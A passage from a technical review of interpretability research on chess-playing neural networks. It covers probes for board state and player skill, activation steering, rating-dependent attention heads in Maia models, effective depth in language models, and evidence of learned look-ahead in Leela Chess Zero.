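Heads that follow one player's moves, or separate source squares from destinations, are concentrated in layers 1 to 7 of the LCB model, and probes recover the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8 of the newer network. So the early heads could be collecting information about which squares pieces leave and reach, which the feed-forward layers use to compute which piece is on each square. But these findings come from two separately trained networks, and the match in depth does not show that the heads supply the information.

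Researchers have not yet demonstrated a circuit for chess, meaning a chain of components traced from the written moves to the model's representation of the board. They have found parts of such a chain in Othello models. In one case, He and colleagues found that a feed-forward layer detected that the latest move had flipped a disc, and attention in the next layer passed this information to a feature describing several squares.

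A researcher could look for a chess circuit by training probes on the LCB model itself, disabling its own-move heads, and checking whether the probes become less accurate at locating the player's own pieces. If the model also made more illegal moves, the researcher could add the correct piece directions back at layer 7. If the moves then became legal again, that would indicate that the heads matter because of what they contribute to the model's representation of the board.

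Even a complete board circuit might not explain every move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a board circuit that affects the moves of an Othello network. Late in the game, however, the network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it represented all 64 squares correctly. It may use a simpler method for endgames, or it may need only part of the board.

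The LCB model's early move preferences raise the same possibility. In the bishop example, e3 was already its preferred move at layer 2. If the LCB model represents the board at about the same depth as the newer network, that preference appeared well before the model had represented the full position.

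## How player skill affects the later layers

A model that imitates chess players has to predict their mistakes as well as their good moves, and the likely mistakes depend on the players' strength. The LCB model receives no ratings, so it can estimate strength only from the moves. Its last five layers may, among other things, adjust its predictions to that estimate.

### Why imitation depends on skill

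Suppose White can take a pawn that is better left alone. Weak players take it 60% of the time and retreat a bishop 20% of the time. Strong players take it 10% of the time and retreat the bishop 70% of the time. If $s$ is the player's level, the best prediction for a move $m$ averages over the possible levels:

$$p(m \mid \text{game}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{game})\; p(m \mid \text{position}, s).$$

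When both skill levels are equally likely, the retreat has a probability of 45% and the capture 35%. If the earlier moves make it 90% likely that White is weak, the capture rises to 55% and the retreat falls to 25%. The most likely move changes even though the prediction uses no new information about what follows from either move.

Players' skill affects their moves enough to matter when predicting them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks each trained on players in one rating range. Each network's accuracy peaked at one player rating and declined on either side of it. Accuracy was lowest, at 46%, when the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100.

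Some newer imitation models receive the players' ratings directly. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a move-sequence model whose input begins with both ratings. Allie represents each rating as a blend of two learned tokens, one for 500 Elo and one for 3000. The LCB model and the two networks that Karvonen trained on Lichess games have no such tokens.

### Skill is easiest to read at the last layer

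Karvonen trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. It was off by 150 Elo points on average, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method could get close.

Karvonen then gave the probe an easier task, telling players below 1550 from players above 2050.

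| Network | Players classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 70.2% |

The gap of about 20 points shows that training made skill much easier to read from the vectors. The skill probes were most accurate at the final layer, whereas the board was easiest to read about three quarters of the way through. Karvonen hypothesises from this difference that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while it estimates the players' skill, then uses that estimate to help choose a move in the last layers.

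The depth of the peak only weakly supports this hypothesis. Skill also became easier to read in deeper layers of the untrained networks, a result Karvonen calls peculiar and doesn't explain. Some of the rise may therefore have nothing to do with what the network learned. A late peak could also mean that the network keeps improving its estimate up to the end, which would leave no later layer to use the final estimate.

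### Adding a skill vector

To test whether the networks use the skill information, Karvonen averaged the internal vectors over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, again between turns 25 and 35. The difference between the averages is the skill vector for layer $\ell$:

$$v^{(\ell)} = \bar h^{(\ell)}_{\text{strong}} - \bar h^{(\ell)}_{\text{weak}}.$$

Adding a small multiple of $v^{(\ell)}$ to the residual stream at every token should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it like a weaker one. Karvonen had the edited networks play 5,000 games per setting against Stockfish at level 0, its weakest level, roughly 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates in per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

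| Network and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

After random openings, the vector raised the 16-layer network's win rate by a factor of 2.6, recovering almost exactly half of the 52.9 percentage points lost to the random moves. In games from the normal starting position, it added less than three points. Karvonen suggests that there was little room for improvement in those games because the average rating in the training games was 1690, above the network's own level.

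*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's blog post about the experiment, explains the large effect after random openings. Strong players do not begin a game with 20 random moves, so a good imitator should continue such a game with weak moves. The skill probe supports this explanation because it classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill. Part of the network's poor play after a random opening was therefore imitation of poor players. The half of the loss that the vector did not recover could come from difficulty with unfamiliar positions or from the crudeness of the edit, and the post does not establish which.

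The increases are better evidence than the decreases, because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse, while improving its play by accident is much harder. Karvonen did guard against the crudest damage by requiring at least 98% of moves to remain legal. The vector may still contain more than skill, since strong and weak players also reach different kinds of positions by turn 25.

These results show that the networks represent something close to player skill and that changing this representation changes how well they play. They are weaker evidence about where the change takes effect. Editing layers 11 to 15 of the 16-layer network and layers 4 to 7 of the smaller one worked best for raising skill. If the numbering starts at zero, as it seems to, these are the last five and the last four layers. That fits the hypothesis about late layers, but Karvonen did not search all the possible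 settings, and editing layers 1 to 15 worked best for lowering skill in the 16-layer network.

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took the 16-layer network and trained ten copies further, each on the games of a different grandmaster. Weights changed more in deeper layers. They also ran pairs of copies on the same positions and compared their internal vectors. The vectors differed more on games by the two grandmasters the pair was trained on than on games by the other eight, and this gap was largest in layers 10 to 14. All ten players are world class, so the differences reflect style more than strength, but information about who is playing still has its clearest effect fairly late in this network.

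It is unclear how much of this applies to the LCB model. Its training games came from a higher-quality collection, where players probably vary less in strength, so estimating skill would improve its predictions less. Davis and Sukthankar also read its layers only during the first five moves by each side, whereas Karvonen avoided early moves because they give little indication of skill. The changes in the top-ranked move that Davis and Sukthankar saw in the late layers during openings are therefore unlikely to come mainly from an estimate of the particular players' strength. The last layers could still be adjusting every prediction to the typical strength of play in the training games.

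### A network with a rating input

When a network has to infer skill, a researcher can change its estimate only by changing the game or the network's internal vectors. Maia-3, a board-input model from *Chessformer*, takes the rating as part of its input, so a researcher can change the rating directly. It was trained on human blitz games from Lichess, resampled so that all skill levels counted equally. The largest version, with 79 million parameters, predicts the human's move 57.1% of the time.

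Maia-3 represents a rating $k$ as a mixture of two learned vectors of 128 numbers:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

The mixture is 14% strong at 700 Elo and 50% strong at 2500. The network attaches one such vector for each player to all 64 square tokens, so every layer can use the ratings.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied how skill affects the depth of computation by changing the rating input while keeping the position and weights fixed. Any difference inside the network must therefore come from the rating. The study used the 23-million-parameter version, which has eight layers of 16 heads, numbered from 0.

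### The causal centre of mass

For each position, Litman removed the output of one attention head, measured how much the logit of a chosen move changed, and repeated this for all 128 heads. The size of the change, ignoring its sign, is the head's causal mass $m_{\ell,n}$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $n$ the head. The causal centre of mass is the average layer, weighted by causal mass:

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell,n} \ell \; m_{\ell,n}}{\sum_{\ell,n} m_{\ell,n}}.$$

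In this invented example, only three heads affect the move.

| Head in | Causal mass at a low rating | Causal mass at a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Layer 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

At the low rating, the centre is $(2 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.2 + 7 \times 0.2)/1.0 = 3.6$. At the high rating, it is $(1.2 + 4.0 + 4.2)/2.0 = 4.7$. The centre is 1.1 layers deeper at the high rating, even though the head in layer 2 matters equally at both. A deeper centre can therefore mean that late heads contribute more, even if no computation has moved from an early layer to a late one.

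The measure does not distinguish heads that lower a move's logit from heads that raise it, and it leaves out the feed-forward layers. As in any ablation of single heads, heads that can replace each other may appear unimportant. Because the measure uses the logit of a single move, a head that raised the logits of all moves equally would have a large causal mass without affecting the choice.

### Forks shift more than other moves

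Litman began with forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, and counted only forks of the king and queen in which the forking piece captures nothing and lands on an adequately defended square. The opponent has to respond to the check and then loses the queen. Litman collected 500 such positions from human games for each of four forking pieces and tested them at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, which took 2,432 ablations per position.

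The main results come from the positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. The last column shows the share of the shift that occurs between 700 and 1100 Elo, calculated from the study's step-by-step figures.

| Forking piece | Positions | Shift from 700 to 2500 Elo (layers) | Share of shift by 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 368 | +0.88 | 57% |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.55 | 47% |
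| Rook | 238 | +0.52 | 56% |
| Pawn | 261 | +0.52 | 69% |

The centre moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces. The shifts were small compared with the depth of the network. For rook forks, the centre moved from about layer 3.1 to 3.6. At least about half of each shift occurred in the first four steps, so rating makes the most difference between beginners and modest club players, and much less between strong and very strong players.

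Litman also shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times and never found a shift as large ($p < 0.001$), which rules out noise. But some effect is expected because the rating is an input to the network, and the test does not help explain the direction of the shift.

Three heads account for much of the change. Removing L2H8 lowers the fork's logit by 0.5 to 0.75 at every rating and for all four pieces, but L2H8's share of the total causal mass declines because the total grows with the rating. On knight forks, the effects of L5H2 and L7H12 grow to between four and eight times their original size, and the two heads together make up 30% of the causal mass at 2500 Elo. The invented example shows the same pattern.

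Litman tentatively suggests that L2H8 computes basic information needed to find any fork, such as where the valuable pieces are, and that the later heads do more specialised work. In one sample position, L2H8 attended to valuable pieces close together on diagonals. L5H2 attended along knight moves, most strongly from a valuable piece to squares where a knight would fork it and another piece. L7H12 did something similar, but less clearly. One position is not enough to establish what a head does, as the earlier attention maps of GPT-2 on chess positions showed.

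If L5H2 does detect forks, it picks out a square where the knight does not yet stand. It would not need to look ahead to do this, because the current position shows the king, the queen and the knight's possible moves. A network can learn that putting a knight on a square a knight's move away from both pieces is usually good, without representing the later capture of the queen.

### Does a deeper centre mean deeper calculation?

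Strong human players tend to plan further ahead than weak ones, and Litman notes that the direction of the shift matches this. The opposite shift would have been just as easy to explain. Princeton professor Tom Griffiths pointed out to Litman that a more skilled network might recognise forks earlier, leaving more layers to use the information.

The study's puzzle results do not fit the comparison with human planning. For 350 puzzles of each type, Litman measured how much further the solution's centre shifted than the best other move's in the same position.

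| Puzzle type | Extra shift (layers) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smothered mate (checkmate by a knight) | +0.300 | 0.258 to 0.344 |
| Undefended piece to capture | +0.235 | 0.182 to 0.286 |
| Mate in 1 | +0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in 3 | +0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Mate in 2 | +0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Very long solution, no mate | +0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Sacrifice | +0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

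The kind of pattern on the board predicts the extra shift much better than the length of the solution does. If longer calculation caused the shift, it should be largest for mate in three and smallest for mate in one, but the intervals for the three mate lengths overlap and mate in one has the highest value. Taking an undefended piece requires almost no calculation, yet it shifts about twice as much as mate in three. Sacrifices, which make sense only because of later moves, show no clear extra shift. The knight forks shift more than any puzzle type, at +0.513.

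So the heads that matter more at high ratings are not simply calculating further ahead. Mate in three could still depend on deeper heads than mate in one at every rating, because the table compares changes, not depths, and both could shift by the same amount as the rating rises.

For knights, Litman also edited positions so that the same move gave only a check or attacked only the queen. The centre of mass shifted by 0.86 layers for the complete fork, compared with 0.40 for the check and 0.34 for the attack on the queen. Litman reads this as consistent with the fork being more than the sum of its parts. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a centre of mass is an average, and the averages for two parts need not add up to the average for the whole.

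### Controls and limits

Maia-3 gives good moves a higher probability as the rating rises, which might by itself make late heads look more important. To check this, Litman measured moves whose probability falls at higher ratings. In positions where the network plays the fork, the best alternative fell from a probability of 0.13–0.15 at 700 Elo to 0.06–0.09 at 2500, yet its centre still moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. Blunders that leave a piece undefended also lost probability, and their centres moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Rising probability therefore can't explain the general shift. Even quiet moves that attack nothing showed the shift, so it isn't specific to tactics.

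A second check used the logit lens instead of ablation. Litman recorded when a fork's provisional logit first exceeded 75% of its final value. This happened later at higher ratings, which confirms that late layers contribute more but does not show that early layers contribute less. Suppose the early layers bring a fork's logit to 3 and the late layers raise it to 4. The threshold is 3, which the early layers reach. If the late layers instead raise it to 6, the threshold becomes 4.5, and the logit crosses it late even though the early layers contribute the same amount.

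All the detailed results come from one version of one network. Litman reports that initial results for the 5- and 79-million-parameter versions look similar, and acknowledges that the rules for identifying forks could be better. The study also provides no direct evidence about the LCB model, which has to reconstruct the position before it can recognise a fork. But it does suggest an alternative explanation that could apply to that model, which is that late layers can become more important because the network is imitating a better player.

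### Weak play with the same information

Giving a network a low rating might make it extract less information from the position or use the same information differently. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in Maia-2, which preceded Maia-3 and also takes ratings as input. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the network blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones.

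Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes for 172 facts about the current board, such as whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and each one's accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across ratings. So when the network, playing at a low rating, left a piece to be captured, its vectors generally still contained the information that the piece was in danger.

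The researchers then retrained only the final output layer, separately for 71 of these facts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the new output layer only on vectors from the highest rating setting, the share in the lowest band still reached 80.0%.

These percentages overstate what a single better output layer could do. Each new layer learned only from positions in which the best move dealt with one fact, so it could do well by favouring moves of that kind. On positions involving other facts, it did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings. The experiment shows that the vectors contain enough information for much better moves, but not that the network normally makes the adjustment in its output layer. The ratings act earlier, in the attention of both transformer layers.

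The results fit well with the steady L2H8 and the growing later heads in Maia-3. In both networks, a low rating leaves basic information in place but changes how much that information affects the move. Jiao and colleagues tested only facts about the current board, so a low rating could still remove information about future moves.

### Effective depth in language models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the similar question of whether a language model uses more of its layers on harder problems. They found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refine the current prediction, and that skipping them hardly affected the computation at later tokens. They also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance. This is much like the causal centre of mass, except that the weights measure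 a layer's effect on later computation instead of on one move. The score did not rise for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more steps.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, define effective depth as the layer where a network switches from building new features to refining its prediction. They locate this layer in three ways: where layers start, on average, to strengthen what is already in the residual stream, where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where more than 30% of the top five tokens match the final ones. The table gives their results for a 64-layer Qwen model and a version of it trained for long reasoning, on everyday language understanding, grade-school mathematics and contest mathematics, in that order.

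| Measure | Original model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening begins | 43, 46, 46 | 42, 42, 46 |
| KL divergence halved | 60, 57, 59 | 58, 55, 57 |
| Top five tokens overlap | 61, 59, 60 | 61, 58, 58 |

Models do not consistently use more layers for contest problems than for everyday sentences, and reasoning training does not increase the depth either. Hu and colleagues attribute the reasoning model's better answers to its longer written reasoning rather than to deeper computation at each token. But changing the task moves the result by at most four layers, while switching from the first measure to either of the others moves it by 11 to 19. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable; for one small model, the KL measure gives layers 20, 1 and 24 on the three tasks.

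Litman sees agreement between this work and the puzzle results, since difficulty does not predict depth in either. The shift with rating is different because a higher rating prompts the network to imitate a different player without making the position harder. Hu and colleagues did not test anything comparable.

The evidence for language models is more mixed when difficulty is better controlled. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories with one-word answers that required combining two to ten relationships. In some of the larger models, plausible answers appeared several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Models also generally used more layers to combine information from different words when the chain of relationships was longer. The effect was clearest in models trained further on the task,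 especially when that training did not try to preserve their general language ability.

A network trained only on chess is closer to those specialised models than to a general language model, so it might also use more layers for longer problems. Measuring the centre of mass for mates in one, two and three at the same rating would test this directly. The puzzles would need to have similar pieces and patterns, because in Maia-3 these affect the shift more than solution length does.

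## How attention heads carry future moves in a network that sees the board

The layer at which a move gains support does not show whether that support is related to later moves. Leela Chess Zero is better suited to a direct test of look-ahead because its network keeps a separate vector for every square of the board, so researchers know where to look for a future move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether the network's choice depends on the move it would play after the opponent's reply.

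### One vector for each square

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines many lines of play and concentrates on the promising ones. Jenner and colleagues used only the policy network, without search. It takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

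The network has about 109 million parameters and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads. Its feed-forward layers expand the vectors to only 1,024 numbers, compared with 3,072 in the LCB model, so it relies on attention to an unusual degree.

The LCB model learned to predict what people play, but Leela's policy network learned to predict the result of a search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the training target. If the search tried move $m$ from the current position $N(m)$ times, training reduces

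$$L = -\sum_m \pi(m) \log p(m), \qquad \pi(m) = \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'} N(m')},$$

where $p(m)$ is the network's probability for the move. A search may favour a sacrifice because it has reached the checkmate that follows. The network has to favour the same sacrifice without that search, which rewards look-ahead inside the layers. It equally rewards any pattern that picks out the right sacrifice.

At the input, each square's vector records the piece on that square and uses another 64 numbers to mark the squares that some kind of piece could reach from it in one move. The network therefore starts with the geometry of the board, which the LCB model has to learn from written games. Leela originally received the last eight positions as well, but Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further to use only the current one, so that they could change a position without making up the moves that led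 to it.

Each attention head in Leela produces a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. The weight in row g6 and column h4 shows how strongly g6 draws on the vector at h4. Since h4 has a vector even when the square is empty, a head can carry information from h4 to the square where the next move ends. Working out how the network computes these weights is harder, because it adds a correction based on the whole board to the usual comparison of queries and keys.

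The output suggests where to look for future moves. The logit of a move from square $s$ to square $d$ depends only on the final vectors at those two squares:

$$z_{s \to d} = S(h_s) \cdot D(h_d),$$

where $S$ and $D$ are small feed-forward networks. Since the network stores its present move on the squares involved, Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might store future moves on their squares too.

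### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In the main example, White wins by moving a knight to g6 (Ng6). Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h-file pawn (hxg6), and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate (Rh4). Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should represent Rh4 while it is choosing Ng6.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. They wanted puzzles that are hard to solve from appearances alone, so they also ran Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set only if it met three conditions:

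- The weak network gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
- The full network gave each of these moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, which makes the reply fairly obvious and the player's next move predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of them, up from 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply is to the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The results therefore describe a narrow class of positions in which sacrifices are very common. In a forum post about the study, Jenner reports that the same mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

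### Replacing the vector at one square

Jenner and colleagues applied activation patching to Leela. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered, or corrupted, version of the board. They then repeated the original run but replaced the vector at one square, after one layer, with the vector from the corrupted run. If the correct move loses probability, the replaced vector must have contained information about the original position that the rest of the network needed.

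The choice of corruption matters because patching with an obvious one would mostly reveal how the network handles obvious threats. Placing a black queen next to h4, for example, would ruin Ng6 for a reason that even a weak player would notice. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's score for it. They also discarded boards that improved the player's prospects, since these often offered a better move, such as capturing a queen. From the rest, they chose the corruption that changed the weak network's predictions least.

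They measured effects in log odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In the example, the corrupted input differs from the original only on h6, so patching h6 has the largest effect in early layers. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, although no piece stands on it yet. In late layers g6 must have the largest effect, because the network computes the logit of Ng6 partly from that square.

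The same sequence appears in the average over all the puzzles. At layer 10 (the Leela studies count from 0), patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the corrupted square and the first move's destination, the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. Because even the largest effect among those 61 squares was much smaller, the third move's destination must matter for some reason specific to the line.

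The experiment shows where important information is stored, but not what that information is. The vector at h4 might represent "a rook will move here next", or it might represent "a rook here would attack the king", which is a fact about the current position. Jenner and colleagues are also unsure why the squares of the opponent's reply have no comparable effect. This may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the player's move look worse.

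### L12H12 links a later move to an earlier one

Information at h4 can affect the score of Ng6 only if it reaches the squares of the knight's move. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, L12H12 had by far the largest average effect of the network's 360 heads. In 29.8% of puzzles, the highest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was on the link from the third move's destination to the first move's destination, which is h4 to g6 in the example.

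The researchers then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, yet removing one of them can change the decision. Sandmann and colleagues found the same link in puzzles where Leela's last layers drop the correct move.

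Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move in the line to an earlier one. Consistent with this, h4 matters most just before layer 12, and g6 matters most after it.

L12H12 doesn't do this in every puzzle. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the player's first move, removing the link had a smaller effect than removing all the head's other weights. The head may be specialised for sacrifices and similar exchanges, so the selection of puzzles makes it look more central than it would in ordinary play. In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles show almost none, which Jenner considers one of the main reasons for scepticism.

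### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

Some of Leela's heads have attention tables that resemble the moves of a particular piece. A knight head links squares that are a knight's move apart, whether or not either holds a knight. Jenner and colleagues inspected the tables and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They also found weaker signs of heads for other pieces but left them out of the test. Kings rarely made the first move in their puzzles, pawns move and capture in different ways, and the network probably handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

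Such heads could work out what a piece would do on a square it has not yet reached. To test this, the researchers removed the links that carry information out of the third move's destination, but only in the heads for the piece making that move. For a rook now on d4 that will land on h4, they removed the links from h4 in the rook heads, except the one between h4 and d4. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but had less access to what the rook would attack from there. The experiment used only lines longer than three moves, where the third move has further consequences to work out.

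The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking either the same square's links in heads for other pieces or the links from a random square had little effect. The number of blocked links is unlikely to explain the difference. There are 49 knight and bishop heads but only 29 rook heads, so a control that covers all the heads for other pieces blocks more links than the main test.

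Of the study's three kinds of evidence, this comes closest to showing that the network computes the consequences of a future move. When a rook is going to h4, the network needs the rook lines from h4, and knight or bishop lines from that square can't replace them. The heads probably also do simpler things, such as detecting which pieces are currently under attack.

### Reading the third move with a probe

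Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move while the network processed only the starting position. They modelled it on the way L12H12 compares two squares. If $t_1$ is the destination of the first move, the probability that the third move ends on square $y$ is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big),$$

where $h_y$ is the vector at square $y$ after a given layer, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32, and $c$ is a learned constant. The probe takes the vector at g6, compares it with the vectors at all 64 squares, and should give h4 the highest score. A similar formula with its own matrices then predicts the square the piece comes from:

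$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U'^\top V' h_{t_3} + c'\big).$$

After layer 12, the probe's accuracy was 92%. The abstract gives this figure for predicting the move, but the paper's plot gives it for predicting the destination square alone. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%. The 92% accuracy is possible only because the researchers had selected puzzles with one clear line that Leela solves correctly.

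A random network is an easy baseline to beat. The weak network used to filter the puzzles would have been a harder baseline, because it has learned about chess but fails to find these lines. If a probe on the weak network also predicted the third move well, that would suggest the move can be recognised from general chess features alone.

Probes for the current board had a further advantage: Karvonen used them to change a network's moves in specific ways, as did Davis and colleagues. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the look-ahead probe's direction often harmed Leela's play, but so did other edits of similar size. His team had no result in which adding a direction made the network prefer a different line. Jenner would therefore not rely on the probe alone, because it shows only a correlation, though one that is plainly about future moves. The interventions do show causes, but their results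 need interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead.

### Lines of five and seven moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to longer lines. Results varied with the type of exchange, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by where each move lands, numbering the destination squares in order of appearance. For example, the line Ng6, hxg6, Rh4 has the pattern 112 because the first two moves end on g6 and the third ends on h4.

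L12H12 matters most for the pattern 112, where patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average. Patterns 122 and 123 did not respond strongly to any single head. In five-move lines, the importance of the fifth move's destination depended on what happened just before it:

| Pattern | What happens on moves 3 to 5 | Effect of patching the fifth move's destination |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves to a new square | Strong |
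| 11234 | All three moves end on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

Cruz found roughly the same order for other moves in a line and concluded that the network handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways. L12H12, for example, can also carry information from the fifth move's destination to the first. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in longer lines without checkmate.

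A mechanism that works at several points in a line is harder to explain as memorization of one combination, but it could still be a general rule for a type of exchange. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit, because probes predicted its destination poorly, though better than on a random network.

The probes also detected information about the opponent's replies, although patching the squares of those replies had no clear effect. Cruz suggests that the network may use this information indirectly. Whether it does matters for any claim that the network calculates, because a player who calculates Rh4 has to consider what Black does after Ng6.

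### Look-ahead along one line and search among several

Most of these experiments follow a single best line, so they could establish look-ahead but not search, which requires comparing lines. In an example from Jenner's post, a network might follow up one promising move and, if the line turns out badly, fall back on a move that generally looks safe. It would have used a future move to choose the present one without comparing lines.

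Cruz tested whether Leela compares candidate moves, using 609 puzzles with two good moves, each with its own follow-up, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the destination square of one move's follow-up often raised the probability of the other move. The network therefore appears to represent the follow-ups to both moves and to use both in choosing between them.

This could happen without any comparison inside the layers, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose moves A and B both have a logit of 2 and all other moves are negligible. If patching lowers B's logit to 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 73%, although A's logit hasn't changed. It would help to know whether A's logit also rises when B's follow-up disappears. If it doesn't, the network evaluates the two lines separately and compares them in the softmax, which would be search only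 in the weakest sense.

Jenner described a more suggestive test to Filan. The researchers set up a few positions with two ways to start a forced checkmate and looked at Leela's value head, the part that estimates the chances of winning. Disrupting one left the estimate high, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. An evaluation should behave this way if it depends on the best available line. The team did not publish the result because they had no reliable way to find many such positions.

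### Separate features for separate moves

L12H12 and the piece-movement heads are only a few parts of a large network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Lin, Jin and colleagues, tries to follow the computation through every layer of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network.

For each feed-forward layer, Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output $y$ from its input $x$ through a small number of active features:

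$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D.$$

Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Unlike the sparse autoencoders that Davis and colleagues used, a transcoder imitates what a layer does to its input. For attention, the researchers used a similar replacement in which each feature carries a single number between squares:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j).$$

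Each term in the sum is square $j$'s contribution to the feature at square $i$. Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature or neuron responded to one thing. The averages were 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for the network's neurons.

To explain a move, Lin and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured the change in the move's probability. They then measured how the important features affected one another and joined them into a graph, which they call a reasoning pathway.

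In the main example, White's queen can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture on g7. The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 guards h7 and Black's rook on f7 does not. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the checkmate to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but subtracting that much reverses the features instead of removing them. When the researchers copied a feature for "Black's rook covers this square" onto h7, the checkmate's probability fell to 9.3%.

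White's own pawn on g2 lowered the probability that BT4 gave to the winning move, which leads to checkmate. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% that BT4 gave when the pawn was not on the board. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower probability to BT4 overestimating the need to defend.

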